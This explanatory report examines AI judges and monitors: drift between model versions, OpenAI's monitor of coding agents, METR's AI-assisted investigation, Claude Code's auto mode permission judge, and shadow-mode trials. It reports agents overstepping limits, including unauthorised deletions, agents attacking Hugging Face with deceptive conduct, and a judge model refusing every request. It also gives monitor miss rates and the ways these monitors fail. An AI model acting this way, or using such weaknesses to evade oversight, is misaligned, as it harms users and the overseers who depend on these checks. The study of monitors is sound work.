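Sunkavalli had 12 language models grade 2,377 school essays in Portuguese and English and compared five pairs of older and newer models. In every pair, the newer model graded more harshly or more leniently on average than the older one, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. If a school had switched models between two year groups, a shift of that size would have looked like a real change in the students' writing.

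Correlation with human grades is a poor way to detect such shifts in severity. It stayed between 0.47 and 0.56 across the 12 judges, while their average grades for the same essays differed by as much as 219 points. A measure of agreement that penalises differences in level did better, moving with severity in four of the five version changes.

Newer judge models are not always stricter or more accurate than their predecessors. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested judges of machine-learning research proposals and found that Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Gemma 4 seemed stricter than Gemma 3 on a small set that included deliberately clean and flawed proposals, but on a broader pool the difference was much smaller and could have been chance. Yang and colleagues found no significant improvement in accuracy in any of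 nine comparisons between successive MiniMax releases.

Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, a failure that an average conceals. If a team had used the scores to select the best 30% of proposals, switching from version 3.1 to 3.2 would have changed 59% of the selection. The model still wrote specific comments on each proposal, and when Zhang and Yang asked it only to list defects, it found more in the flawed proposals than in the clean ones. A reviewer who read its explanations would therefore have had little reason to suspect the scores. Rewording the prompt restored some of the variation in the scores.

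Zhang and Yang distinguish three kinds of change, each of which calls for a different response.

| What changes | Sign on a fixed set of items | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Overall severity | Scores shift up or down but the order stays much the same | Recalibrate the scores or threshold |
| The relative weight of the criteria | Items change places by more than repeated runs of one version would explain | Score the items again with the new judge |
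| The ability to tell items apart | Most items get the same score | Don't use the new judge |

They propose running a test of about 200 calls before the new judge takes over, to find out which kind of shift has occurred. Smaller tests can detect a plain shift in severity. In Sunkavalli's study, 20 essays revealed four of the five shifts, and the smallest would have needed about 100.

A handful of saved answers would be enough to detect a change as large as MagicSchool's. Suppose the company had kept five answers that the old judge reliably passed. If the upgraded judge passed only 11% of such answers, it would have a 90% chance of flagging at least four of the five, and the team could have identified the cause within minutes. The team would still need human verdicts on the answers to find out which version was right, since a stricter judge may be more accurate.

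*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) turns this idea into a continuous check. The operator sets aside a fixed group of human-labeled items, called anchors, and has the current judge score one at regular intervals. A change in the product can't affect the anchors, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels shifts, the judge must have changed.

A test repeated after every new item will eventually raise a false alarm by chance. When Li repeated a conventional test at the 5% level this way, it raised an alarm in 75% of simulated streams where nothing had changed. Li's own test works like a series of bets. Two imaginary gamblers each start with a stake of 1. On each anchor, one bets that the judge has become harsher and the other bets that it has become more lenient. If the judge hasn't changed, neither can expect to make money, and each has at most a 1 in 40 chance of ever reaching 40.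 Raising an alarm when either gambler reaches 40 therefore gives a false positive rate of at most 5%, however long the monitoring lasts. A judge that gives several scores per item needs a threshold higher than 40.

When a judge changes, the product alarm may go off before the judge has scored enough anchors to trigger the anchor alarm. Li therefore attributes the product alarm to the product only if no anchor alarm follows within a waiting period of a set number of items. The method identified an unannounced switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash as a judge change in all 60 trials. When Li made the judge's prompt stricter, which also triggered false alarms about the product, the method identified the cause in 110 of 120 trials with a waiting period of 300 items.

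The anchor set should include ordinary traffic, because Zhang and Yang's result for Gemma suggests that a set with many obviously good and bad examples can exaggerate a shift. An operator can avoid some changes by requesting a fixed version of a model, but only while the vendor offers it. One of Sunkavalli's 12 judges became unavailable halfway through the study.

### OpenAI's monitor of its coding agents

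In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitor that reviews the work of its internal coding agents and sends suspicious cases to human teams. It ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, then among the company's most capable models, and had access to the agents' written reasoning as well as their actions. The monitor raised roughly 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them in deliberate tests, across tens of millions of agent runs. IT Brief UK reports that no real conversation triggered the highest level. The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, as well as incidents they had not.

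A monitor can flag every fault that employees report and still miss many others. Employees can report only what they notice, and these faults are probably the easiest for a monitor to detect. If 200 of 1,000 faulty interactions were conspicuous and 800 were subtle, a monitor that caught all the conspicuous ones and a fifth of the subtle ones would catch 360. If employees reported 40 faults, all conspicuous, the monitor would have flagged all 40 and found 320 more, but its false negative rate would still be 64%.

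The comparison would estimate the false negative rate only if employees reported a random sample of all faults. Even then, if they reported only ten faults and the monitor had caught them all, the 95% upper limit for its false negative rate would still be 26%.

The absence of alerts at the highest level is similarly hard to interpret. That level covers rare behaviour such as coherent scheming, where an agent pursues a hidden plan against its developers. If the monitor detected only one such case in ten, 28 cases would still have had a 5% chance of producing no alert. If it detected nine in ten, two cases would almost certainly have produced at least one.

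Checking a random sample of the runs that the monitor passed is impractical at this scale, because serious faults may be so rare that people would have to read tens of thousands of runs to find one. Deliberate tests are more practical, because OpenAI knows which faults its testers planted and can calculate the share that the monitor caught. That rate applies only to the kinds of fault the testers thought of, but it would be a better guide to misses than the comparison with employee reports.

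### AI analysts that people could barely check

Reviewers can usually open a flagged item and decide whether the judge was right, but this is much harder when the items are very long. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an inquiry into how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, compares the transcripts to 10,000 novels, or more than 500 per investigator per day.

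The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These AI analysts searched the material, wrote summaries and selected a few passages for people to inspect. They produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to follow and often failed to highlight the most important findings. The selected passages were hard to interpret without a lot of surrounding context. The investigators tried to check the work by hand but largely had to trust it.

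Some errors went unnoticed for a long time. One AI analyst left out a large amount of data when it prepared a figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. METR expects more errors that nobody caught.

The AI analysts also tended to accept the point of view of the agents whose transcripts they read. In one case, an analyst's summary did not make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. The investigators asked a second analyst, running the same model, to look again. It made the error worse by suggesting that the summary might have made the conduct sound too concerning, partly because other agents involved had approved it. The investigators saw no evidence that either analyst had deliberately misled them.

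However, the investigators could not rule out deliberate deception by the AI analysts in general. They noticed no lies but were not confident that they would have noticed them. About 5% of the agents under investigation ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the model was partly reviewing its own conduct. METR also worried that reading transcripts of agents cooperating in forbidden activity might make the analysts more inclined to do the same.

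The investigators got more reliable results from questions with a definite answer that they could test on a sample. They checked whether OpenAI's initial selection of about 285 transcripts was complete by taking 100 random messages that agents had sent and looking for the transcripts in which the agents wrote them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three. OpenAI later traced six of the 15 with a more thorough search, so the original search had missed at least half of those it could have found. Both results still supported the conclusion that most of the relevant activity was missing, and OpenAI then supplied a much larger set.

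Ryan Greenblatt, the investigator from Redwood Research, half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied heavily on AI. Albergotti takes the episode as evidence that using AI to keep other AI in check currently falls short. METR gives a more mixed assessment. It believes that a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the AI analysts' errors, but that the investigation would have been impossible in the available time without the analysts.

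How far to trust a finding depends on how a person could check it. When an AI analyst reports that an agent did something, an investigator can look for it in the transcript, but no single passage can confirm a report that there was no strong evidence of agents deceiving people. METR had measured the error rates of AI judges on MALT's labelled transcripts, but had no error rates for these analysts on this material. It says their searches can't rule out clearer cases of deception, especially if there were only a few.

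## A judge that blocks actions: Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code is a coding agent from Anthropic that edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. It originally asked permission before most of these steps. Users accepted 93% of the requests, and Anthropic describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Some users turned off permission checks entirely. Auto mode is an option between manual approval and no checks. An AI judge reads actions before they run and allows or blocks them.

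### From a proposed action to a verdict

Every action goes through the same steps, and many never reach the judge:

1. Claude Code checks the action against rules the user has set. A matching rule usually settles the matter. Auto mode suspends rules so broad that they would let the agent run any code, because the judge would then never see the most dangerous commands.
2. Reading and searching files goes ahead without the judge, and so do most edits inside the project folder. Anthropic's reason for exempting the edits is that users can review them through version control.
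3. Almost everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to the judge's first stage. It answers yes or no in a single token (a word or part of a word), without reasoning, and its prompt tells it to err towards blocking. If it passes the action, the action runs.
4. If the first stage flags the action, a second stage gets the same material, with a final instruction to reason carefully before deciding. Its verdict stands.

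The prompt lists more than 20 kinds of action to block, such as destroying data or sending it outside the organisation, followed by a few exceptions. The judge compares an action with both lists and then checks whether the user authorised it. Anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In the branch example, "clean up old branches" doesn't mention the shared remote branches, so the judge should block their deletion.

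The judge receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic found that adding the explanations and outputs made the judge worse at catching overreach. Showing it only the commands gave the lowest false negative rate, but the judge then blocked things the user had plainly asked for. Even with the chosen design, if an agent cancels job "abc123" and the user never named that job, the judge can't determine whether the agent looked up the ID or invented it.

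After a block, the agent may look for a safer route but has instructions not to work around the decision. In March 2026, a run with no user present ended after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *permission modes*, such a run now continues and only the blocked action fails. This makes false alarms less disruptive in unattended work, but it also means that repeated blocks no longer stop an agent that keeps attempting something dangerous.

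### Error rates in March 2026

Anthropic tested the judge, then running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, on three sets of actions. In "overeager" actions, the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user would have approved.

| Test set | Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions | False positive rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | False negative rate | 6.6% | 17% |
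| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | False negative rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

As with MagicSchool's repeated runs, the second stage can only clear flags, so false alarms can only fall and misses can only rise. If the first stage misses a share m of the dangerous actions, and the second stage clears a share c of those the first stage caught, the whole system misses

m + (1 − m)c

With m at 6.6% and a total of 17%, c is about 11%. By the same reasoning, the second stage clears about 95% of the false alarms. Any dangerous action it clears adds to the misses, and even if it cleared none, the system would still miss the 6.6% that the first stage let through. Anthropic tells the first stage to err towards blocking because the second stage can correct false alarms but never checks the actions that the first stage lets through.

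The 17% miss rate is much less certain than the 0.4% false positive rate. Nine misses in 52 cases are compatible with a true rate of roughly 9% to 30%, while about 40 false alarms in 10,000 put the false positive rate between about 0.3% and 0.5%. The first-stage figure of 6.6% isn't a whole number of cases out of 52, so it may be an average over several runs.

The 52 cases are also a selected group, which Anthropic took from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The set is missing dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and those may be harder for the judge to detect too.

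In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the prompt, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

### Why one right block in six can be enough

If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the precision of the judge's blocks is

0.83 / (0.83 + 999 × 0.004) ≈ 17%

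so about one block in six is right. In 100,000 actions, the judge would stop 83 dangerous ones, let 17 through and block about 400 acceptable ones.

Most of the 400 wrong blocks only led to a retry, so the correct blocks can easily prevent more harm than the wrong ones cause. In one session at Anthropic, the judge stopped commands that would have shut down hundreds of graphics processors during training runs.

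Retries are workable only because the second stage removes most false alarms. With the first stage alone, a session would reach the limit of 20 blocks after about 235 acceptable actions on average, compared with about 5,000 with both stages.

### A stress test with an 81% false negative rate

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on requests that were deliberately unclear about what the agent was allowed to change. They wrote 128 requests for routine maintenance, such as cancelling old computing jobs or deleting stale branches, and listed the permitted targets for each. They varied how specific the wording was, how many targets the request might cover and how sensitive the environment was.

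The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, 142 of them unauthorised. Auto mode let 115 of the 142 go ahead, a false negative rate of 81% (95% confidence interval: 74% to 87%). Only 160 of the 253 actions reached the judge. Among those, it missed 70% of the unauthorised actions and blocked 32% of the authorised ones.

An AI model, Claude Opus, decided which actions were unauthorised. A person checked 50 of its labels and agreed with 44. If the same share of all the labels were wrong, about 30 actions would be mislabelled. Even if all 30 were acceptable actions that Ji and colleagues had counted as misses, the false negative rate would still be 76%, so labelling errors can't explain the result.

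Auto mode also barely improved the outcome of whole tasks. The agent completed 32.8% of the 128 tasks safely under auto mode, compared with 29.7% without any permission checks. That difference of about four tasks could easily be due to chance.

The 81% and Anthropic's 17% can both be true because a false negative rate depends on which faults are in the test. Anthropic's cases came from ordinary work and were noticeable enough for someone to object. Ji and colleagues placed authorised and unauthorised targets side by side, so the judge had to work out the exact limits of a vague request, which is also what Anthropic's judge found hardest. The 81% also includes actions the judge never saw, but the rate among those it did see, 70%, is still far above Anthropic's figure.

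The miss rate an ordinary user should expect depends on the mix of dangerous actions in real use. If one in ten resembled those in the stress test and the rest resembled Anthropic's 52, auto mode would miss about 23%. If half did, it would miss about 49%. Nobody has measured this mix, and it probably varies between users, because some write much vaguer requests than others.

The judge was stricter where more was at stake. In the high-impact environments, auto mode caught 25% of the unauthorised actions, compared with 12% in the low-impact ones. But it also blocked 35% of the authorised actions, compared with 9%. This looks more like a lower threshold for blocking than a better ability to tell authorised and unauthorised actions apart.

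### The same test with the rules stated

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a November rerun of the benchmark with a newer version of Claude Code, whose judge used Claude Sonnet 5. The table counts only actions that reached the judge.

| Test | Unauthorised actions missed | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
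| Ji and colleagues, April | 64 of 91 (70%) | 22 of 69 (32%) |
| Yang and colleagues, November | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |

The newer version may be no better. The test included only 24 unauthorised actions, so the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 72%. The judge was also inconsistent. When Yang and colleagues gave it the same 24 actions twice more, it missed 10 the first time and 16 the second. In the November test, it blocked 46% of the unauthorised actions and 37% of the authorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

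Yang and colleagues then examined why 143 actions by Claude Code and two competing products counted as unauthorised. For 132 of them, the rule that made the action unauthorised appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. For example, a user asks the agent to delete old test files for certain tickets. The answer key permits deleting only the user's own files, but the request doesn't mention that limit.

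When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating the limits to each request, the share of the same actions that Claude Code's judge missed fell from 67% to 8%, and the share it wrongly blocked fell from 42% to 2%. The 67% and 42% come from a fresh run on the original requests, so they differ from the figures in the table. Much of the high miss rate therefore reflects missing instructions rather than an inability to apply a rule. But the added sentences came from the answer key and were written to be complete, while real users will forget some limits or state them badly.

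It is debatable whether letting such an action through is the judge's mistake. The judge couldn't have known the unstated rule, but Anthropic prompts it to treat anything the user hasn't authorised as forbidden. A judge that followed this strictly would have blocked the unauthorised actions, but also many that the user wanted, because it can't tell them apart when the request is vague. The better remedy is for the user to state the limits, or for the agent to ask. When Yang and colleagues reran the tasks with the limits in the request, none of the three agents attempted an unauthorised action.

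A stronger model did not solve the problem either. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1. But Opus refused all 197 requests that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 acceptable actions, wrong blocks rose from 23 to 134.

OpenAI has had the same difficulty with a similar feature for its coding agent Codex, released in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the feature as a separate agent that approves or denies actions crossing a security boundary. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, this reviewing agent missed 78 of 84 unauthorised actions and wrongly blocked 12 of 116 authorised ones. Each product judged its own agent's actions, so these figures can't be used to rank the two judges.

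### Tests against deliberate attacks

The requests in the stress tests were vague but honest. In a two-week pilot, the safety organisation Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of coding sessions. Anthropic used the successful attacks to strengthen the judge, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protected, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

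The test used unseen attacks, so it is better evidence than a test on the cases used for tuning. But Anthropic's August post gives no false positive rate for the strengthened judge, so some of the improvement may have come from blocking more actions overall, including harmless ones. Anthropic also warns against reading the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic.

Another outside evaluation, by Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text on a web page or in a file to take control of the agent. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Even with the permission checks switched off, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models, so there were almost no successful attacks for auto mode to prevent.

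### Harm in flagged sessions, with and without the judge

Anthropic compared real sessions in auto mode with sessions where users approved actions by hand. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that allowed such use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm in each session was and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Anthropic counted harm as serious if it scored at least 7 on a 10-point severity scale, the level of deleting rows from a production database.

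Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap held at every severity cutoff that Anthropic tested, not only at 7, but it doesn't establish that auto mode prevented the harm.

The percentages cover only flagged sessions, and the safety systems may flag manual and auto mode sessions at different rates. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, 24 of which contain serious harm. If the systems flag 381 manual sessions and 1,000 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the reported rates are 6.3% and 2.4%, although harm is equally common in both modes. This could happen, for instance, if the safety systems treat a blocked attempt as a reason for review.

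Anthropic also didn't assign users to a mode at random. Auto mode was still optional in May and June, and people may have avoided it for their riskiest work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at Gusto who switches out of auto mode and checks each step by hand when a session involves production infrastructure. If many users do this, manual sessions will contain more serious harm even if the judge prevents none.

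The third weakness is that a model graded the outcomes. The gap is 3.9 percentage points, so if the grader wrongly found serious unrequested harm in 4% of the manual sessions and in none of the others, that error alone would account for the gap. People could check for this by grading a random sample of sessions from each mode without knowing which mode each session came from.

Other biases may make auto mode look worse than it is. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. If auto mode sessions therefore contain more actions, each session has more opportunities for harm, and a per-session comparison understates the judge's benefit. Anthropic published no session counts, so the size of the random error is also unknown.

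Randomly assigning real users to the two modes would remove the bias that comes from users choosing their own mode. Anthropic's controlled study of 1,053 paid testers compared people with the judge on planted commands and did not measure harm in real work.

### From research preview to default

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 24 March | Anthropic offers auto mode as a research preview on its Team plan |
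| 10 July | All Claude Code users can turn it on |
| 14 August | It becomes the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans |
| 22 October | Anthropic announces that it will become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week |

The first two dates come from Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). In recent versions, auto mode is the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan, though organisations can turn it off. The judge now runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default and has new rules and more information about the user's code, so the error rates from March apply to an earlier version of the judge.

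A default also reaches people who never weighed the risks. Anthropic's advice is more cautious than the rollout might suggest. In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who had been skipping permission checks, but arguably a step backwards for those who carefully approved every action. The August post that announced the new default advises people to review high-stakes production changes by hand. The current documentation says auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and should not replace review of sensitive operations.

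This caution is reasonable given the March figures. If an agent attempts four dangerous actions over several months, and the judge has an independent 17% chance of missing each one, there is about an even chance that at least one goes ahead. A user can accept that risk for files that are easy to restore, but not for a production database without a backup.

Users can reduce their dependence on the judge with fixed rules. If a user tells the agent in conversation not to push code, the judge treats this as a reason to block, but the instruction can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space. Anthropic therefore recommends a deny rule, which applies whatever the judge decides, for anything that must never happen. Engineers at the self-driving company Nuro use deny rules for the most dangerous commands, such as those that delete whole folders, and leave the rest to the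 judge.

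## Shadow mode: running a judge before it may act

Anthropic measured the error rates of Claude Code's judge on actions it had already collected. A shadow trial instead tests a judge on live traffic before its verdicts have any effect. The operator can see how it performs on the real mix of items, with the real base rate of faults, and the judge's early mistakes do no harm. Hospitals test diagnostic AI the same way in "silent trials", and much of the evidence on shadow mode comes from these trials.

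### Steps of a trial

1. The operator freezes the judge: its model version, prompt, criteria and text-generation settings. If any of these changes halfway, the results before and after describe two different judges.
2. Before anyone sees the data, the operator writes down the exit conditions, which are the results the judge must achieve to gain any power.
3. The judge assesses live items. The system records every verdict, its cost and delay, and any time-outs or unusable replies.
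4. People label a random sample of flags and passes without seeing the verdicts.
5. The operator sets the threshold on one part of the labelled sample and measures both error rates on the rest. Error rates from the items used to choose the threshold would look too good.
6. The operator compares the results with the exit conditions. If the judge fails, the operator changes it and runs a new trial on new traffic.

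*AgentTrustCI* (2026), a proposal for testing AI agents, recommends keeping most of these records and reporting disagreements between the judge and people separately for each kind of fault. The judge's delay matters because a judge that takes 30 seconds per verdict may be fast enough for a review queue but too slow for approving commands.

The people who handle the live items must not see the verdicts either. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, tested a model that predicts from ultrasound images whether an infant's swollen kidney is obstructed. They counted a kidney as obstructed if the child eventually had surgery for it. If the clinicians had seen the predictions, they might have operated more often on the kidneys the model flagged, making the model look more accurate than it was. A separate research team therefore recorded the predictions.

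### Exit conditions that a broken detector could meet

The people who decide whether a judge is ready are often the ones who built it, so they have reasons to read unclear results favourably. Wu (2026), in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, tried to prevent this by fixing the exit conditions before reading the shadow data. Wu's detector looks for fabricated content in the daily output of an AI agent system. Five fixed rules read each text, and a language-model judge examines only the texts that a rule flags. Wu set three conditions:

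- No recurring kind of false alarm remains unfixed.
- The detector has caught at least one confirmed fault, or has raised no flags at all.
- Days without flags cost almost nothing.

On its first live run, just before the official trial period, the detector flagged a star-rating field that about ten sources legitimately repeat. Wu corrected the rule the same day. The detector then ran for 26 days without a flag, met all three conditions and moved to what Wu calls enforcing mode, in which a flag lowers a quality score and alerts a person but blocks nothing. It raised no flags in the next 12 recorded days. Precision was therefore zero divided by zero, which Wu reported as undefined, as the analysis rules required.

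Fixing the conditions in advance kept Wu from presenting the absence of flags as success, but the three conditions were too weak, because a detector that could detect nothing would have met them all. Wu's detector came close to that. While preparing the switch to enforcing mode, Wu found that the setting meant to activate it never reached the program. After Wu fixed this, the flags still couldn't affect the score on the first day because the program added them too late. The trial also didn't test the language-model judge, which never ran because no rule fired.

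A stronger condition would require the judge to flag a set number of faults planted in the live system. An operator also needs a limit on the false positive rate, based on review capacity or the harm a wrong block would do. The upper end of the confidence interval for the measured rate should be compared with that limit. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) also recommends setting the required level of agreement with human labels in advance and repeating the check whenever the vendor updates the model.

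### Widening the judge's powers in stages

A judge that passes can gain power gradually. In the branch example, the operator would first only log the verdicts, then send flags to a person while the agent keeps working. Next, the operator might let the judge block one narrow class of action, such as deleting shared branches when a user is present to answer a question. Each stage needs its own exit conditions, because the same error does more harm as the judge gains power.

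*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a gateway between a company's staff and several AI models. New usage limits run in shadow mode until administrators turn on enforcement with a separate switch, which they can set for a single pilot group. The limits count usage without an AI judge, but the design would suit one. The gateway also shows administrators which version of a policy it has saved and which it is enforcing, and a similar display might have exposed Wu's disconnected switch.

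Wu could return the detector to shadow mode by changing one setting. Doing the same with a judge that approves commands would be dangerous unless another check replaced it, because every action would go ahead unchecked. Manual approval is a safer fallback. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends testing the fallback before full deployment, during a pilot in which the system has limited privileges and people approve its actions.

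Some judges should never progress to automation. In *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026) distinguish silent use, human review before action, human review afterwards and automation. They stress that these are not necessarily a sequence and that review before action may remain the right arrangement permanently.

### Recidiviz's four phases

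Recidiviz, a nonprofit that makes software for prisons and probation services, uses a staged plan to decide how much of an AI system's output people need to read. The system transcribes meetings between officers and the people they supervise and extracts the important information. Inagaki (2026), in *How We Deploy AI, and Why We Do It Carefully*, gives the phases:

| Phase | Officers testing it | Who reviews the output | Meetings per week |
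|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Supervised | 1–2 | People review everything | 20 |
| 2. Limited unsupervised | Up to 5 | People review everything, and an AI judge runs in parallel | 50 |
| 3. Capped unsupervised | Up to 10 | People review 10%, including everything flagged | 200 |
| 4. General availability | Up to 20 | The judge reviews everything, and people review a sample | No limit |

Reviewers grade an output "BAD" if it could lead to a wrong official response, for example by recording that someone uses drugs when they said they don't. They grade it "PARTIAL" if it has a significant error without that risk. The rates of both grades must fall below a threshold that gets stricter with each phase, and a sustained rise in errors sends the system back a phase.

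Phase 2 works like a shadow trial in which humans label every item, so it can reveal the judge's misses as well as its false alarms. But ten weeks at the maximum volume would cover only 500 meetings, which would include just five bad outputs if the rate of bad outputs were 1%. A judge that caught all five could still have a false negative rate as high as 45%.

In phase 3, the flagged outputs count towards the 10% that people review. With 200 meetings, reviewers would make 20 checks, so 5 flags would leave 15 checks for outputs the judge passed, and 18 flags would leave 2. Reviewers would therefore check least for missed faults when flags rise, although a rise may be a sign that something has changed. A separate quota for passed outputs would avoid this. Inagaki gives neither the thresholds nor the judge's error rates, so the plan shows how to stage a judge's role but is not evidence that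 the staging works.

### What live traffic reveals

The kidney model by Kwong and colleagues had done well on past cases, but in the silent trial, from August to December 2020, it flagged every kidney.

| | Past cases | First silent trial | Same images after a repair | Second silent trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of ranking an obstructed kidney above a clear one | 90% | 50% | 85% | 91% |
| False negative rate | 8% | 0% | 2% | 3% |
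| False positive rate | 31% | 100% | 68% | 46% |

The team first suspected that the model's performance had dropped because the new patients were younger than those in the training data and more often had the obstruction on the right side. Giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney barely helped. The main cause was the file format. The training images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and converting the new images to JPEG restored most of the model's ability to rank them. The team then retrained the model with the first trial's data and tested it on new patients in the second trial.

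After the repair, the model ranked kidneys nearly as well as it had in the original test, but at a threshold chosen before the trial it flagged 68% of the clear ones, up from 31%. An operator who checked only the ranking would have missed this, so operators need to set the threshold on live data.

The base rate of obstructed kidneys was also lower in the second trial, at 11% compared with 26% in the first. Precision therefore fell from about 34% after the repair to about 20% in the second trial, even though the false positive rate had improved.

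An AI judge can fail if the live system formats or shortens its input differently from the test set. Wu's detector once processed only the first 2,000 characters of a complete text. Because this excerpt ended in the middle of a word, the detector flagged the text as cut off.

The closest clinical parallel to an AI judge is a system of language models that reads doctors' notes for side effects of cancer immunotherapy. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an F1 score of 0.92 for detecting current side effects in past notes. When the system ran silently on 884 new notes over three months, its F1 score was 0.72 for current side effects and 0.79 for past ones.

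These figures are not directly comparable, because the silent trial combined detection with labels for whether the doctor blamed the treatment and how certain the doctor was. But the system had scored at least 0.91 on each of the three labels in the past notes, so the extra labels alone probably don't explain the drop. Gallifant and colleagues attribute the drop to changes in the patients and in how doctors write notes.

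Such drops are common but not universal. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies and found that strong results on past data often did not persist under more realistic conditions. One of the models, whose predictions clinicians never saw, stayed stable while clinical practice changed.

A hospital's silent trial may be a poor test of the model. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes another review, which found huge variation in how researchers conduct silent trials and no formal guidelines. Some trials used measures with no clinical value, and others gave no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting.

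AI companies have published less detail. Anthropic ran a safety classifier, a model that screens requests for dangerous content, in shadow mode on production traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that the classifier would have refused 0.05% of requests. Like the alert count of OpenAI's monitor, this figure is an upper limit on false alarms but doesn't measure misses.

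### What nobody sees once a judge blocks

In shadow mode, the judge flags actions without blocking them. This lets the operator find out what a flagged action did, which isn't possible if the action is blocked.

The payments company Stripe has this problem with card fraud. A payment proves fraudulent when the cardholder disputes it, which can happen only if the payment went through. According to Stripe's documentation, businesses cannot know which blocked charges would have turned out to be fraudulent. The blocked payments also drop out of the data for training the next model. The abstract of a talk at PyData, a data analysis conference series, warns that a model trained only on completed payments would have too few examples of fraud and would "forget" how to detect it.

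In medicine, acting on a correct warning can make it look false. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) describes how predictions can change the outcomes they predict. If a warning prompts a doctor to give antibiotics and the patient recovers, the record shows a warning with no illness after it.

How serious the problem is for an AI judge depends on what makes an action faulty. A reviewer can often tell from the user's request and the blocked command that the user never authorised a deletion, but it is harder to tell whether a script would have crashed a server or whether the user would have minded. Blocking also removes a source of labels. Some of Anthropic's 52 overeager actions came to light because someone flagged them afterwards, and nobody can flag the consequences of an action that never ran.

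### A small random exempt group

One remedy is to let a random share of flagged items through and see what happens. Manapat's *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* explains Stripe's method with invented numbers. A model scores a million payments and would block any that score above 50, but the company lets a random 5% of those through.

| | Score of 50 or less | Score above 50 |
|---|---|---|
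| Payments | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Allowed through | 900,000 | 5,000 |
| Fraudulent among those allowed | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Estimated fraudulent in total | 10,000 | 80,000 |

Of the 5,000 exempt payments, 4,000 are fraudulent, so the model's precision is about 80%. Each exempt payment represents 20 flagged ones, so an estimated 80,000 payments above the threshold are fraudulent. The model therefore catches about 80,000 of 90,000 fraudulent payments, a false negative rate of 11%. Without the weighting, an analyst would count only 4,000 of 14,000 fraudulent payments as caught and wrongly conclude that the model misses 71% of fraud.

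The exempt share can vary with the score. Manapat recommends letting more payments through just above the threshold, where the model is least certain, and almost none at the top of the scale. The analyst then weights each exempt payment by 1/p, where p is its probability of exemption. At a probability of 1 in 1,000, one exempt payment counts as 1,000, so a few such cases can swing the estimate.

Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, argue for a similar group in medicine, made up of patients whose treatment the risk score doesn't guide. A larger group gives better data for updating the score, but more patients go without its help. The paper describes how to calculate the size that best balances the two.

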